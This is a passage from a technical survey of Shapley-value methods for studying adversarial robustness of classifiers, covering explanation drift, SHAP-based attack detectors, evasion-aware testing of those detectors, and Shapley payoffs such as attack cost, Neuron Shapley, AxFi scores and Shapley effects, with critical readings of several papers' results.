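Positive and negative changes in SHAP values can cancel, so features can drift while the output stays the same. This happens in the earlier network $f=\text{ReLU}(a)+2\,\text{ReLU}(b-a)+2\,\text{ReLU}(c-a)$ at the input $(1,0,0)$, with the eight binary background inputs. Raising $b$ to 0.2 leaves the output at 1, but the SHAP value of $b$ rises from −0.25 to −0.15 and that of $a$ falls from 0 to −0.1. Both features drift by 0.1, although $b$ can't affect the output at this input.

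Drift can also miss a sensitive feature. For interventional SHAP and a linear model, a feature's drift is its slope times the average distance the attack moved it. If the attack doesn't move a feature with a large slope, that feature's drift is zero. FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero slope by the same $\varepsilon$, so drift is proportional to the slope and ranks features by sensitivity. But the slopes alone give the same ranking with much less computation.

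### A study of phishing sites and network traffic

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured drift and slopes on the same networks. One dataset had 11,000 web addresses labelled as phishing or legitimate, with 30 features each. The other, UNSW-NB15, had 175,000 network-traffic records labelled as normal or malicious, with 42 features each. For each dataset, they standardized the features and trained a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They attacked each network with FGSM and PGD at ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the results over three random seeds.

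They then took 256 random test inputs from each dataset and computed each feature's drift and its gradient sensitivity, the average size of the slope of the loss:

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|\right].$$

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the features with high sensitivity are largely those with high drift. However, for the phishing data, they name different features for each. The sensitive ones are insecure forms, the number of dashes in the address and frequent domain-name mismatches. The ones that drifted most are two percentages that describe where a page's links and resources lead. The full rankings may still overlap, but Rajhans and Khawarey don't report a rank correlation or the number of shared features.

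If the network were nearly linear, the two rankings should agree under FGSM, because the attack moves every standardized feature by the same amount. A real disagreement would therefore suggest that much of the drift came from interactions or changed classes. At the largest budget, FGSM reduced accuracy on the phishing data from 0.91 to 0.30, so most predictions must have changed. Rajhans and Khawarey don't state which output they explained, so it's impossible to tell how much these changes contributed to the drift. The two measures also weight inputs differently. The loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct, so $S_i$ depends mostly on errors and uncertain predictions.

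PGD seemed much weaker than FGSM and left accuracy on the phishing data at 0.72, which is surprising because PGD recalculates the gradient at every step. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that the projection back into the allowed region made its perturbations smaller. A simpler explanation is that they used ten steps of 0.01, which can't move a feature by more than 0.1, and six of their ten budgets were larger than that. At a budget of 0.3, the projection had no effect, and FGSM could move each feature three times as far as PGD could. PGD would have needed at least 30 steps of 0.01 to use the whole budget.

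They also tested adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. FGSM examples with a budget of 0.05 made up 20% of each batch. To summarize the results, they used a robustness index, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the largest:

$$RI=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Index, FGSM | Index, PGD |
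|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phishing | Adversarial | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Network traffic | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Network traffic | Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The last row can't be right if the attacks only lower accuracy, because an average of numbers no larger than 0.73 can't be 0.78 or 0.92. An attack can correct a wrong prediction by accident, but PGD would have to correct most of the network's errors, so a mistake in the calculation or the table seems more likely. The paper has smaller discrepancies too. Elsewhere it gives the PGD index for the ordinary phishing network as 0.76, and its abstract gives the largest gain from adversarial training as 9%, although the gains in this table range from 0.10 to 0.19.

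Adversarial training probably helped on the phishing data, since FGSM used its full budget there and the index has a value that is at least possible. The study provides little evidence that drift and sensitivity identify the same features.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies the same drift measure to tree ensembles and a small network. It averages the drift over all features at each budget, divides by the average drift at the largest budget, and turns the curve into an Explainability Stability Index. The division removes the size of the drift, so a model with average drifts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 at three budgets gets the same index as one with drifts of 1, 2 and 3. The paper acknowledges this and recommends the index for studying one model across budgets, not for comparing models. The paper used KernelSHAP for the small network, so part of the measured drift there may be sampling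 error.

### Explanations that move while the prediction stays put

An analyst can rule out a changed class as the cause of drift in SHAP values by accepting only perturbations that preserve the predicted class. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) does this for network traffic classifiers. The test applies ten small random changes to each of 50 benign and 50 malicious records, then keeps up to five per record that preserve the predicted class and leave the confidence about the same. The changes are limited to nine continuous measurements, such as the traffic rate, with noise scaled to 1% of each measurement's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values).

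The test compares the explanations in several ways, because each can miss a change that another detects. For example, if every SHAP value doubled, the order of the features and the relative sizes of their values would stay the same, so only a measure of absolute size would detect the change.

Deliberate perturbations can change an explanation much more than random ones. In one of their attacks on explanations, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still correctly recognised the truck. Even with random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the ImageNet pictures stayed in the top 1,000.

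For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest. The two tended to be roughly perpendicular, so an attack on the explanation may reveal little about how to flip the prediction.

They also attacked influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that affected it most, but they did not attack SHAP. However, their version of DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule with an average image as the reference, which is the calculation DeepSHAP makes for a single baseline. The result is therefore a reason for caution about DeepSHAP, but not necessarily about exact SHAP values.

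### A weak explanation method or a weak network

The max-pooling unit from earlier shows how different the two can be. Suppose its inputs are $a=4.51$ and $b=4.5$, with the rest at zero, and an attacker lowers $a$ to 4.49. The output falls only from 4.51 to 4.50.

| | $a$ and $b$ before | $a$ and $b$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values | 2.26 and 2.25 | 2.245 and 2.255 |
| DeepSHAP, Rescale rule | 4.51 and 0 | 0 and 4.50 |

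DeepSHAP moves all the credit from one input to the other, although the exact SHAP values barely change. The change in the DeepSHAP values comes from the approximation, and the unit is stable. An engineer who saw only the DeepSHAP values might waste time looking for a weakness in the network.

In other cases, the explanation changes because the network itself behaves differently at the new input. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the slope is correct both before and after their attack, and that the network causes the large difference between the two slopes.

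Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that tests of explanation methods should separate these two causes. Most tests treat inputs as similar if they look alike or are numerically close, but the network may respond to them very differently. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the explanations of those copies differ, the difference could come from the network rather than the explanation method.

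Kiourti and colleagues therefore call two inputs similar only if the network's outputs are close as well:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. They score a method by the average distance between its explanation of $x$ and its explanations of similar inputs. To produce those inputs, they train a generative network separately for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture.

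One study compared a well-trained and a poorly trained network on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. An existing measure of stability ranked the explanation methods differently on the two networks. For instance, on CIFAR-10 it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one. The study's new measure gave the same ranking for both. The study tested eight methods, including DeepLIFT and Greedy-AS, but not SHAP.

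A stable ranking of methods across networks doesn't prove that the measure has isolated the methods' own faults, because the score depends on the scale of the attributions. A method that always produces small numbers would do well on any network. The example images also allow the logit to differ by up to 5, which is a loose standard of similarity. With two classes and the other logit unchanged, a difference of 5 would multiply the odds by about 150.

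Two inputs can also produce the same output for different reasons. If the max-pooling unit first receives 5 and 4, then 4 and 5, the output is 5 both times, but the exact SHAP values correctly change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3.

An engineer looking for fragile features wants to find the network's weaknesses, which was not the goal of Kiourti and colleagues. Their distinction is still useful. Before treating drift as a sign of fragility, the engineer can recompute the largest changes with exact SHAP or a well-sampled estimator. If the drift disappears, the approximation caused it.

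### How far SHAP values can move

Exact SHAP values can't jump in the way the DeepSHAP values did. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on how much they can change. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves. With $d$ features, and with missing values taken from a baseline or independently from the background data,

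$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The bound follows from the definition of SHAP. When the input moves, the payoff of each coalition changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$, because the replacement values for the missing features stay the same. A marginal contribution is the difference between two payoffs, so it changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|_2$. Each of the $d$ SHAP values is an average of marginal contributions, so it has the same limit. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors of SHAP values is therefore at most $2L\sqrt d\,\|x-x'\|_2$.

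This bound is often much larger than the actual change in SHAP values. In the loan model, $3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$, moving every feature by 0.1 changes the SHAP values by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in absolute value. That is a Euclidean distance of 0.37, while the bound is 2.24, about six times as large. Lin and colleagues also describe their bounds as conservative, because $L$ has to cover the steepest part of the model.

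Explanations based on slopes have no such limit. For $f=\text{ReLU}(a)$, moving $a$ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the slope from 0 to 1, but with a baseline of zero, the SHAP value changes only from 0 to 0.001. Limiting how much a slope-based explanation can change requires the slopes to change gradually, but in a ReLU network they change abruptly.

Large drift in exact SHAP values after a small perturbation does provide some evidence of fragility, because the bound also works in reverse:

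$$L\ge\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{2\sqrt d\,\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

If 30 features each move by 0.1 and the total drift is 3, the model must have a slope of at least 0.5 somewhere. But the steep part may be far from the input, on the mixed rows SHAP uses to fill in missing features. The bound also doesn't identify which feature is responsible.

The limit is looser for conditional SHAP, because changing the known features also changes the likely values of the missing ones. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size of the model's output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For two standardized, normally distributed features, $M$ is about 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5 and about 5 if it is 0.99. In the second case, the constant for a model that outputs probabilities rises from $L$ to about $L+10$. If two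 features always agree, like the thermometers in the earlier example, there is no finite bound of this kind.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and MNIST and found that SHAP values changed less under perturbation when they used stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so encourages a smaller $L$. They conclude that making explanations more stable is largely a matter of making the model more stable.

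### Detecting attacked inputs

Unusual SHAP values may show that someone has tampered with an input, even when drift doesn't locate a fragile feature. The detector compares the input's SHAP values with those of ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need the original version.

Fidel and colleagues built the early detector described at the beginning, which uses SHAP values for neurons near the end of the network. For CIFAR-10, it used 640 values per image, one for each combination of 64 neurons and ten classes. To test whether it would recognise unfamiliar attacks, they left one attack at a time out of the training data and then tested the detector on it. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, about the same as for attacks included in training.

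Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, trained an attack detector without using attacked inputs. They first trained a classifier to recognise malicious traffic from 39 features, using data from a test network of 105 connected devices. They then computed DeepSHAP values for unaltered malicious traffic and trained a network called an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct those values. The detector reports an attack when the reconstruction error for a new set of SHAP values exceeds a threshold, set so that about 1% of clean validation inputs would exceed it.

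They tested the detector on 10,000 attacked inputs for each of three methods, including DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route to another class:

| Attack | Missed by the SHAP detector | Missed by the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

The SHAP detector also raised 45 false alarms on 10,000 clean inputs, compared with 265 for the other model. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because Sharma and colleagues describe the other model both as trained on FGSM examples and as trained only on clean data. They also don't report the size of the perturbations, which matters because an attack that gives a yes-or-no field a value of 0.3 would be easy to catch without SHAP.

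Sharma and colleagues also list identical SHAP values under FGSM and DeepFool for all 39 features, although the two attacks work differently and the detector missed a different number of examples under each. One column is probably a copy of the other. Under PGD, whose column is different, the time between packets rose from 33rd to 4th in the SHAP ranking. A feature called "Number" stayed first under every attack, which they take as a sign of robustness. But a feature can keep its SHAP value because the attacker changed something else, as feature $a$ showed in the first example.

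SHAP values were a much less reliable warning in Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. They ran seven attacks against four tree-based models on data about hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP value of every feature among ordinary training examples. They then counted the successful attacks in which at least one SHAP value fell outside the range for the predicted class. The table summarizes the 28 combinations of attack and model for each dataset:

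| Dataset | Lowest share detected | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 22% | 73% | 100% |
| Intensive care | 0% | 4% | 29% |
| Video transmissions | 0% | 6% | 90% |

The high rates for Twitter users may partly reflect false alarms. The training data contained only about 400 different hateful users, and a new value from the same distribution falls outside the range of 400 earlier ones about 0.5% of the time. If the 115 features were independent and had no tied values, more than 40% of ordinary new users in that class would trigger the detector. The intensive-care data covered far more patients, which widens the ranges and makes both false alarms and detections rarer. Itzhakev and colleagues report false-alarm rates for two detectors that examine the feature values directly, but not for the SHAP rule.

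SHAP sometimes caught altered inputs that those other detectors missed. For one attack on the video data, it flagged 90% of the altered inputs, while the detectors based on feature values found almost none. But for an attack on one of the Twitter models, SHAP flagged 26% of the altered inputs, while one of the other detectors flagged nearly all of them. Using both kinds of detector therefore makes sense if their combined false-alarm rate is acceptable.

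### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these three studies tested an attacker trying to evade the SHAP detector. Sharma and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier, but the attacks targeted only the classifier. Itzhakev and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the model and had similar data, and left models with built-in defenses to future work. Fidel and colleagues also left this test for later, even though they cite a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten earlier detectors.

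Fidel and colleagues expected such an attack to be difficult because, in their view, the calculation of SHAP values isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow its gradient. This offers little protection for the version of SHAP they used, which builds on DeepLIFT, because Ghorbani and colleagues had already used gradients to manipulate DeepLIFT explanations. For ReLU networks, Ghorbani and colleagues designed the perturbation on a smoothed copy of the network and then applied it successfully to the original. They kept the predicted class fixed, whereas an attacker here would have to change the class and also produce SHAP values typical of the new one, which may be harder.

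A proper test would give the attacker both goals at once. If $s(x)$ is the detector's score, such as the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the attack would look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L(x+\delta)-\lambda\,s(x+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The tester should try several values of $\lambda$ and count only the inputs that fool the classifier and stay below the detector's threshold.

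An attacker with a copy of the detector could also generate many successful attacks without using the detector's gradients, then submit the one with the lowest score. If the detector caught 99% of attacks and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one undetected attack 63% of the time. Attempts on the same input are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but a detection rate for single attempts doesn't measure how well the detector withstands repeated ones.

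## Using Shapley values to divide up robustness itself

Shapley's rule divides whatever the payoff function measures. SHAP values divide the model's output, so a feature that cannot flip the prediction can still get a large share. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, warn against treating such scores as measures of vulnerability. An analyst can instead apply Shapley's rule to a payoff that measures fragility directly. Researchers have tried at least four such payoffs: the difficulty of an attack, the success of an attack, the number of adversarial examples and the variance of the output.

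### The cost of an attack

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how large a perturbation an attacker needs when only part of an image may change. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, so the players are 64 regions. The payoff of a set $S$ of regions is

$$\text{cost}(S)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{class}(x+\delta)=t\;\text{ and }\;\delta_i=0\text{ outside }S,$$

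where $t$ is a wrong class chosen in advance. This is the distance that Hsieh and colleagues used to test rankings, except that the attacker has to reach a particular class.

If no region may change, no attack can succeed and the cost is infinite. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a border that makes the image a sixth wider and taller. For the empty coalition, the attacker can then change only the border, which has 36% of the original image's area.

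A region's attribution is the average fall in cost when the attacker gains access to it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\text{cost}(S)-\text{cost}(S\cup\{i\})\big].$$

(The formula in the paper subtracts the other way round, which makes useful regions negative, but the figures show them as positive.)

The loan model, $3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$, is small enough to calculate by hand. Take the applicant with a score of 0.9, and add a fourth input with a slope of 1 that the attacker can always change, like the border. The costs are then

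$$\text{cost}_2(S)=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}},\qquad \text{cost}_\infty(S)=\frac{0.9}{1+\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|}.$$

| | Income | Tenure | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change in the full $L_2$ attack | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attribution, $L_2$ | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Size of change in the full $L_\infty$ attack | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attribution, $L_\infty$ | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

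The $L_\infty$ attack changes every input by the same amount, so the perturbation does not show which input matters most. The attributions still rank income first and tenure last under both norms.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three trained networks on four image datasets. In one photograph of a girl, the $L_\infty$ perturbation covered the whole picture, but the attributions were concentrated on her face. To measure the overlap between two maps, they rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, then divided the sum of the smaller values in each region by the sum of the larger ones. The overlap between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ was 0.68 to 0.76 for the attributions and 0.47 to 0.67 for the sizes of the perturbations, and it was higher for the attributions in all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

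Each of these averages comes from only 10 images. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would overlap by about 0.5, so an overlap of 0.7 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. The chance level also depends on how the values are distributed, so a comparison with shuffled maps would have been useful.

Some regions had negative attributions, which would mean that the attack needed a larger perturbation when it had access to them. An ideal attacker could leave such a region unchanged, so access to it can never increase the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The negative values must come from attacks that failed to find that smallest perturbation.

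A feature's attribution also doesn't exactly measure how much protecting it would help. In the loan model, protecting income raises the $L_2$ perturbation an attacker needs from 0.23 to 0.37, while protecting debt raises it only to 0.27. Debt's attribution is two-thirds of income's, but protecting debt adds less than a third as much to the perturbation needed. The two measures differ because the Shapley value includes cases where the attacker can change few other features, which makes access to any feature valuable.

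A weak border exaggerates this effect. If the fourth input had a slope of 0.1, the attacker would need a change of size 9.0 for the empty coalition, and the $L_2$ attributions would be 3.09 for income, 2.71 for tenure and 2.96 for debt. They are nearly equal because whichever feature becomes available first eliminates most of that change. Wang and colleagues report that their maps changed little with the width of the border or the number of regions.

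Each payoff in this game requires a complete attack. One random order of 64 regions takes 65 attacks, so 100 orders take 6,500 attacks for one image and one target class. An engineer deciding which single region to protect needs only 65 attacks, one with every region open and 64 with a different region closed each time.

### Dividing one attack among its pixels

In a second game, Wang and colleagues start from a finished perturbation $\delta$ and ask which of its pixels did the work. The players are the perturbed pixels, and the payoff is the attacker's margin when only the pixels in $S$ have changed:

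$$z(S)=g_t(x+\delta_S)-g_\ell(x+\delta_S).$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the perturbation with every pixel outside $S$ set to zero, and $g_t$ and $g_\ell$ are the logits of the target class and the true class. The pixels' Shapley values add up to the total rise in the margin.

This is ordinary SHAP applied to the margin, with the attacked image as the input and the original as the baseline. Every mixed image is therefore within the attacker's budget. A pixel with a high value contributed a lot to this attack, but a different attack on the same image might not use it.

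Pixels may also work together. Wang and colleagues define the interaction of a group $S$ as

$$I[S]=\phi'_S-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,$$

where $\phi'_S$ is the group's Shapley value when its members act as a single player. They interpret a positive number as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

The formula doesn't always fit that interpretation. Suppose the margin rises by 1 only if two pixels both change. Each pixel gets 1/2 and the merged pair gets 1, so the interaction is zero, although changing either pixel alone has no effect. If three pixels must all change, merging two of them lowers their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2, as in the earlier grouping example, so their interaction is −1/6, which would count as conflict. One remedy is to calculate each $\phi_i$ with the rest of the group left unperturbed. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the first example and 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2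 in the second.

Wang and colleagues used their formula to merge neighbouring pixels with strong interactions, positive or negative, into larger components. These often didn't match visible parts of the picture. One covered a girl's neck, her hair and several areas with no obvious meaning. In normally trained networks, 56% to 69% of the components lay mainly on the object rather than the background, compared with 79% to 90% in networks trained on adversarial examples. However, because of the problem with the formula, it is unclear whether the pixels within a component work together.

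The calculation is also approximate. Wang and colleagues split each pixel's perturbation into many equal parts, estimate each part's contribution from the slope, and add up the estimates. But splitting a player can change the credit it gets, just as merging players can. As the parts get smaller, the result approaches integrated gradients, which would give all the credit to one input of the earlier max-pooling unit.

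### Neurons that attacks rely on

The players can also be parts of the network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. To remove a filter, they fix its output at its average value and leave the rest of the network as it is. The payoff of a set $S$ of active filters is

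$$V(S)=\text{attack success rate}-\text{accuracy on clean images}.$$

The attack was PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each image. A filter scores highly if it helps the attack more than it helps ordinary classification. If both depend on it equally, its score can be close to zero.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored the filters with accuracy alone as the payoff, and tried neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons:

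| Filters removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| 16 with the highest attack scores | 0.1% | 67% |
| 20 chosen by neuron conductance | About 0.1% | 53% |
| 10 with the highest accuracy scores | Not reported | 38% |
| 20 with the highest accuracy scores | Not reported | 8% |
| 20 chosen at random | Not reported | 74% |

The two sets of Shapley scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3. Removing the 16 filters with the highest attack scores reduced accuracy far less than removing the 10 most important for accuracy, so scoring filters by the attack payoff identified filters that ordinary importance scores would have missed.

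A classifier guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would also choose the attacker's target 0.1% of the time, and an attack counts as failed even if the image ends up in some other wrong class. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the modified network classified the attacked images correctly. Ghorbani and Zou report that the network assigned a large portion of them to their true classes, which is better evidence that removing the filters helped.

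Removing the filters cut the success rate of attacks designed on other networks by an average of 37%, but Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design new attacks that work. The scores therefore identify filters that a particular attack relied on, and other filters may be just as useful to a new one. To find filters that every attack needs, an analyst would have to design the attack again for each reduced network. With 30 steps per attack, as here, each payoff would take at least 30 times as much computation as a single run.

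Even with two shortcuts, the calculation for the accuracy payoff already took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is usually enough to stop Inception-v3 working, so the algorithm skips the rest of each order and counts the remaining contributions as zero. It also stops sampling a filter once the filter's confidence interval is clearly above or below the cutoff for the top 100. This second shortcut, a multi-armed bandit method, reduced the number of samples by about 91% on a smaller network.

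A high score for a filter doesn't show which input to protect, because each filter responds to a pattern that can appear anywhere in the image. The method suits an engineer who can modify the network, but not one who can only protect its inputs.

### Adversarial examples that a feature rules out

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, return to input features. Their AxFi scores measure how many adversarial examples become impossible when a feature is held fixed. To compute these scores, they first find every minimal set of features whose change can flip the prediction. These sets are the contrastive explanations from the discussion of logical relevance.

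In their example, features 1 and 3 can each be 0, 1 or 2, and feature 2 can be 0 or 1. The model predicts class 1 if feature 3 is 2, except at the input $(1,0,2)$. It also predicts class 1 whenever feature 1 is 2 and feature 2 is 1. All other inputs are in class 0. The input to explain is $(2,1,2)$, which is in class 1. No change to a single feature can flip the prediction, but a change to any pair can:

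| Minimal set | Inputs that flip the prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1,0,2) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | (2,0,0), (2,0,1) | 2 |

Call the minimal sets $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and their weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$. If the features in $S$ can't change, they rule out every adversarial example whose minimal set includes at least one of them. The payoff is the total weight of those sets, divided by the number of sets:

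$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\,S\cap Y_k\neq\emptyset}w_k.$$

Fixing any one member of a set rules out all of its examples, so the members share the credit equally. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is therefore

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\,j\in Y_k}\frac{w_k}{|Y_k|}.$$

Feature 1 gets (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 0.83, feature 2 gets (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 0.5, and feature 3 gets (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1. With all 18 inputs equally likely, ordinary SHAP gives 0.19, 0.14 and 0.28, which rank the features in the same order.

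SHAP and AxFi can give nonzero scores to entirely different features. In the earlier network with binary features $a$, $b$ and $c$, only $a$ could change the output, but SHAP gave 0 to $a$ and −0.25 to each of the others. AxFi gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$ and $c$ if each output value counts as a separate prediction. Huang and colleagues prove that a feature has a positive AxFi score exactly when it is logically relevant.

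AxFi also makes finer distinctions than the payoff of 1 for coalitions that guarantee the prediction and 0 for all others. In the example with three features, any two guarantee the prediction and no single one does, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 under that payoff. AxFi takes into account that fixing feature 3 alone rules out six of the seven adversarial examples, while fixing feature 2 alone rules out only three.

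The number of adversarial examples depends on how finely the features are recorded. If feature 3 had 200 possible values instead of three, it could have far more adversarial examples without being any more fragile. For each minimal set, the software therefore uses the share of inputs that flip the prediction when only the features in that set can change. In the example, these shares are 1/6, 4/9 and 1/3, and the scores become 0.10, 0.08 and 0.13.

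Dividing by the number of minimal sets can make comparisons between inputs misleading. If one input has a single minimal set with a weight of 4, its scores add up to 4. If another has that same set and two more, each with a weight of 1, its scores add up to only 2, although an attacker has more ways to flip it. Averaging AxFi scores over many inputs could therefore make the most vulnerable ones count too little.

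Like that yes-or-no payoff, AxFi doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes unless the analyst limits how far the features can move. Huang and colleagues suggest considering only inputs close to the original, mainly to reduce computation. With a budget of 0.2 per feature, the only minimal set for the loan applicant with a score of 0.9 is income and debt, so those two features would share the credit equally and tenure would get none.

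The main obstacle is scaling to large networks. No minimal set can contain another, but 20 features can still have as many as 184,756 minimal sets. Finding each one requires proving that no smaller set could flip the prediction, and counting the adversarial examples is generally intractable. Huang and colleagues tested decision trees, boosted trees and logistic regression, but no neural networks. The computation took less than a hundredth of a second per input for a single decision tree. For boosted trees trained on a dataset of vehicles, it took about 490 seconds, even though the researchers estimated the weights from samples, whereas SHAP took a thousandth of a second.

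On ten datasets, the average similarity between the top of the AxFi ranking and the top of the ranking by absolute SHAP value ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of method clearly affects which features rank highest. But Huang and colleagues did not perturb the top features in each ranking to see which set flipped more predictions, so these results don't show which ranking is better at finding fragile features.

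### Output variance

The fourth payoff doesn't require an attack. In 2014, Art Owen proposed measuring how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each uncertain input. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define a coalition's payoff as the variance its inputs explain:

$$v(S)=\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big).$$

The resulting Shapley values, called Shapley effects, are never negative and add up to the total variance of the output. Song, Nelson and Staum write in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that the most common older measures may not add up to the total, because they don't handle interactions adequately. Suppose $f=bc$, where $b$ and $c$ are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Knowing only one input explains none of the variance, but knowing both explains all of it. One older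 measure gives each input 0 and another gives each input 1, while the Shapley effects are 1/2 each.

Song and colleagues also showed that replacing the payoff with $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{\bar S})]$ gives the same Shapley effects. This new payoff is the average variance that remains when the inputs outside $S$ are known and those in $S$ are not. It is easier to interpret as fragility because it measures how much the output varies when only the features in $S$ vary.

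Shapley effects usually describe variation across a whole population. To study one input, an analyst can make $X$ a noisy copy of it. Symmetric noise, which was useless for SHAP, works here because variance squares the differences, so increases and decreases can't cancel. For $f=x^2$ and noise of ±0.1, SHAP gave the same value at $x=0$ and $x=100$. The Shapley effect is 0 at $x=0$, where both noisy copies give the same output, and 400 at $x=100$. Its square root, 20, is the slope of 200 times the noise of 0.1.

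In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect is its squared slope multiplied by its variance. Equal noise on the three loan features therefore gives income 64% of the output variance, debt 29% and tenure 7%. Because the slopes are squared, income's share is about nine times tenure's, even though its slope is only three times as large.

With independent noise, estimating Shapley effects takes fairly little computation. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) describes a standard method. The analyst draws two random inputs and replaces the first input's values with the second's, one feature at a time in random order. After each replacement, the analyst calculates half the squared difference between the current output and the original one. The increase since the previous step is the contribution of the feature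 just replaced, and the average over many repetitions is its Shapley effect. With 30 features, 1,000 repetitions take 31,000 runs of the network.

Swapping values one at a time fails when the inputs depend on each other, because it can create impossible combinations. The analyst has to draw the changed features from their distribution given the unchanged ones, for many subsets of features. Hirono and Goda do this with a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps that only gradually settles into the right distribution. Stopping the chain early normally biases the result, so they run a second copy one step behind and use the differences between the two to remove the bias. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimates are right on average and the expected computing time is finite.

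Dependent inputs also make the scores harder to interpret. If $f=x_1$ and a second, unused input has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, Owen and Prieur's formula gives the unused input 32% of the variance. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to an unused input because it is correlated with a used one. To look for inputs that a fault or an attacker could exploit, the analyst should add independent noise to each input, even if the inputs are normally correlated. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, extend the approach to interactions between inputs.

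### From variance to flips

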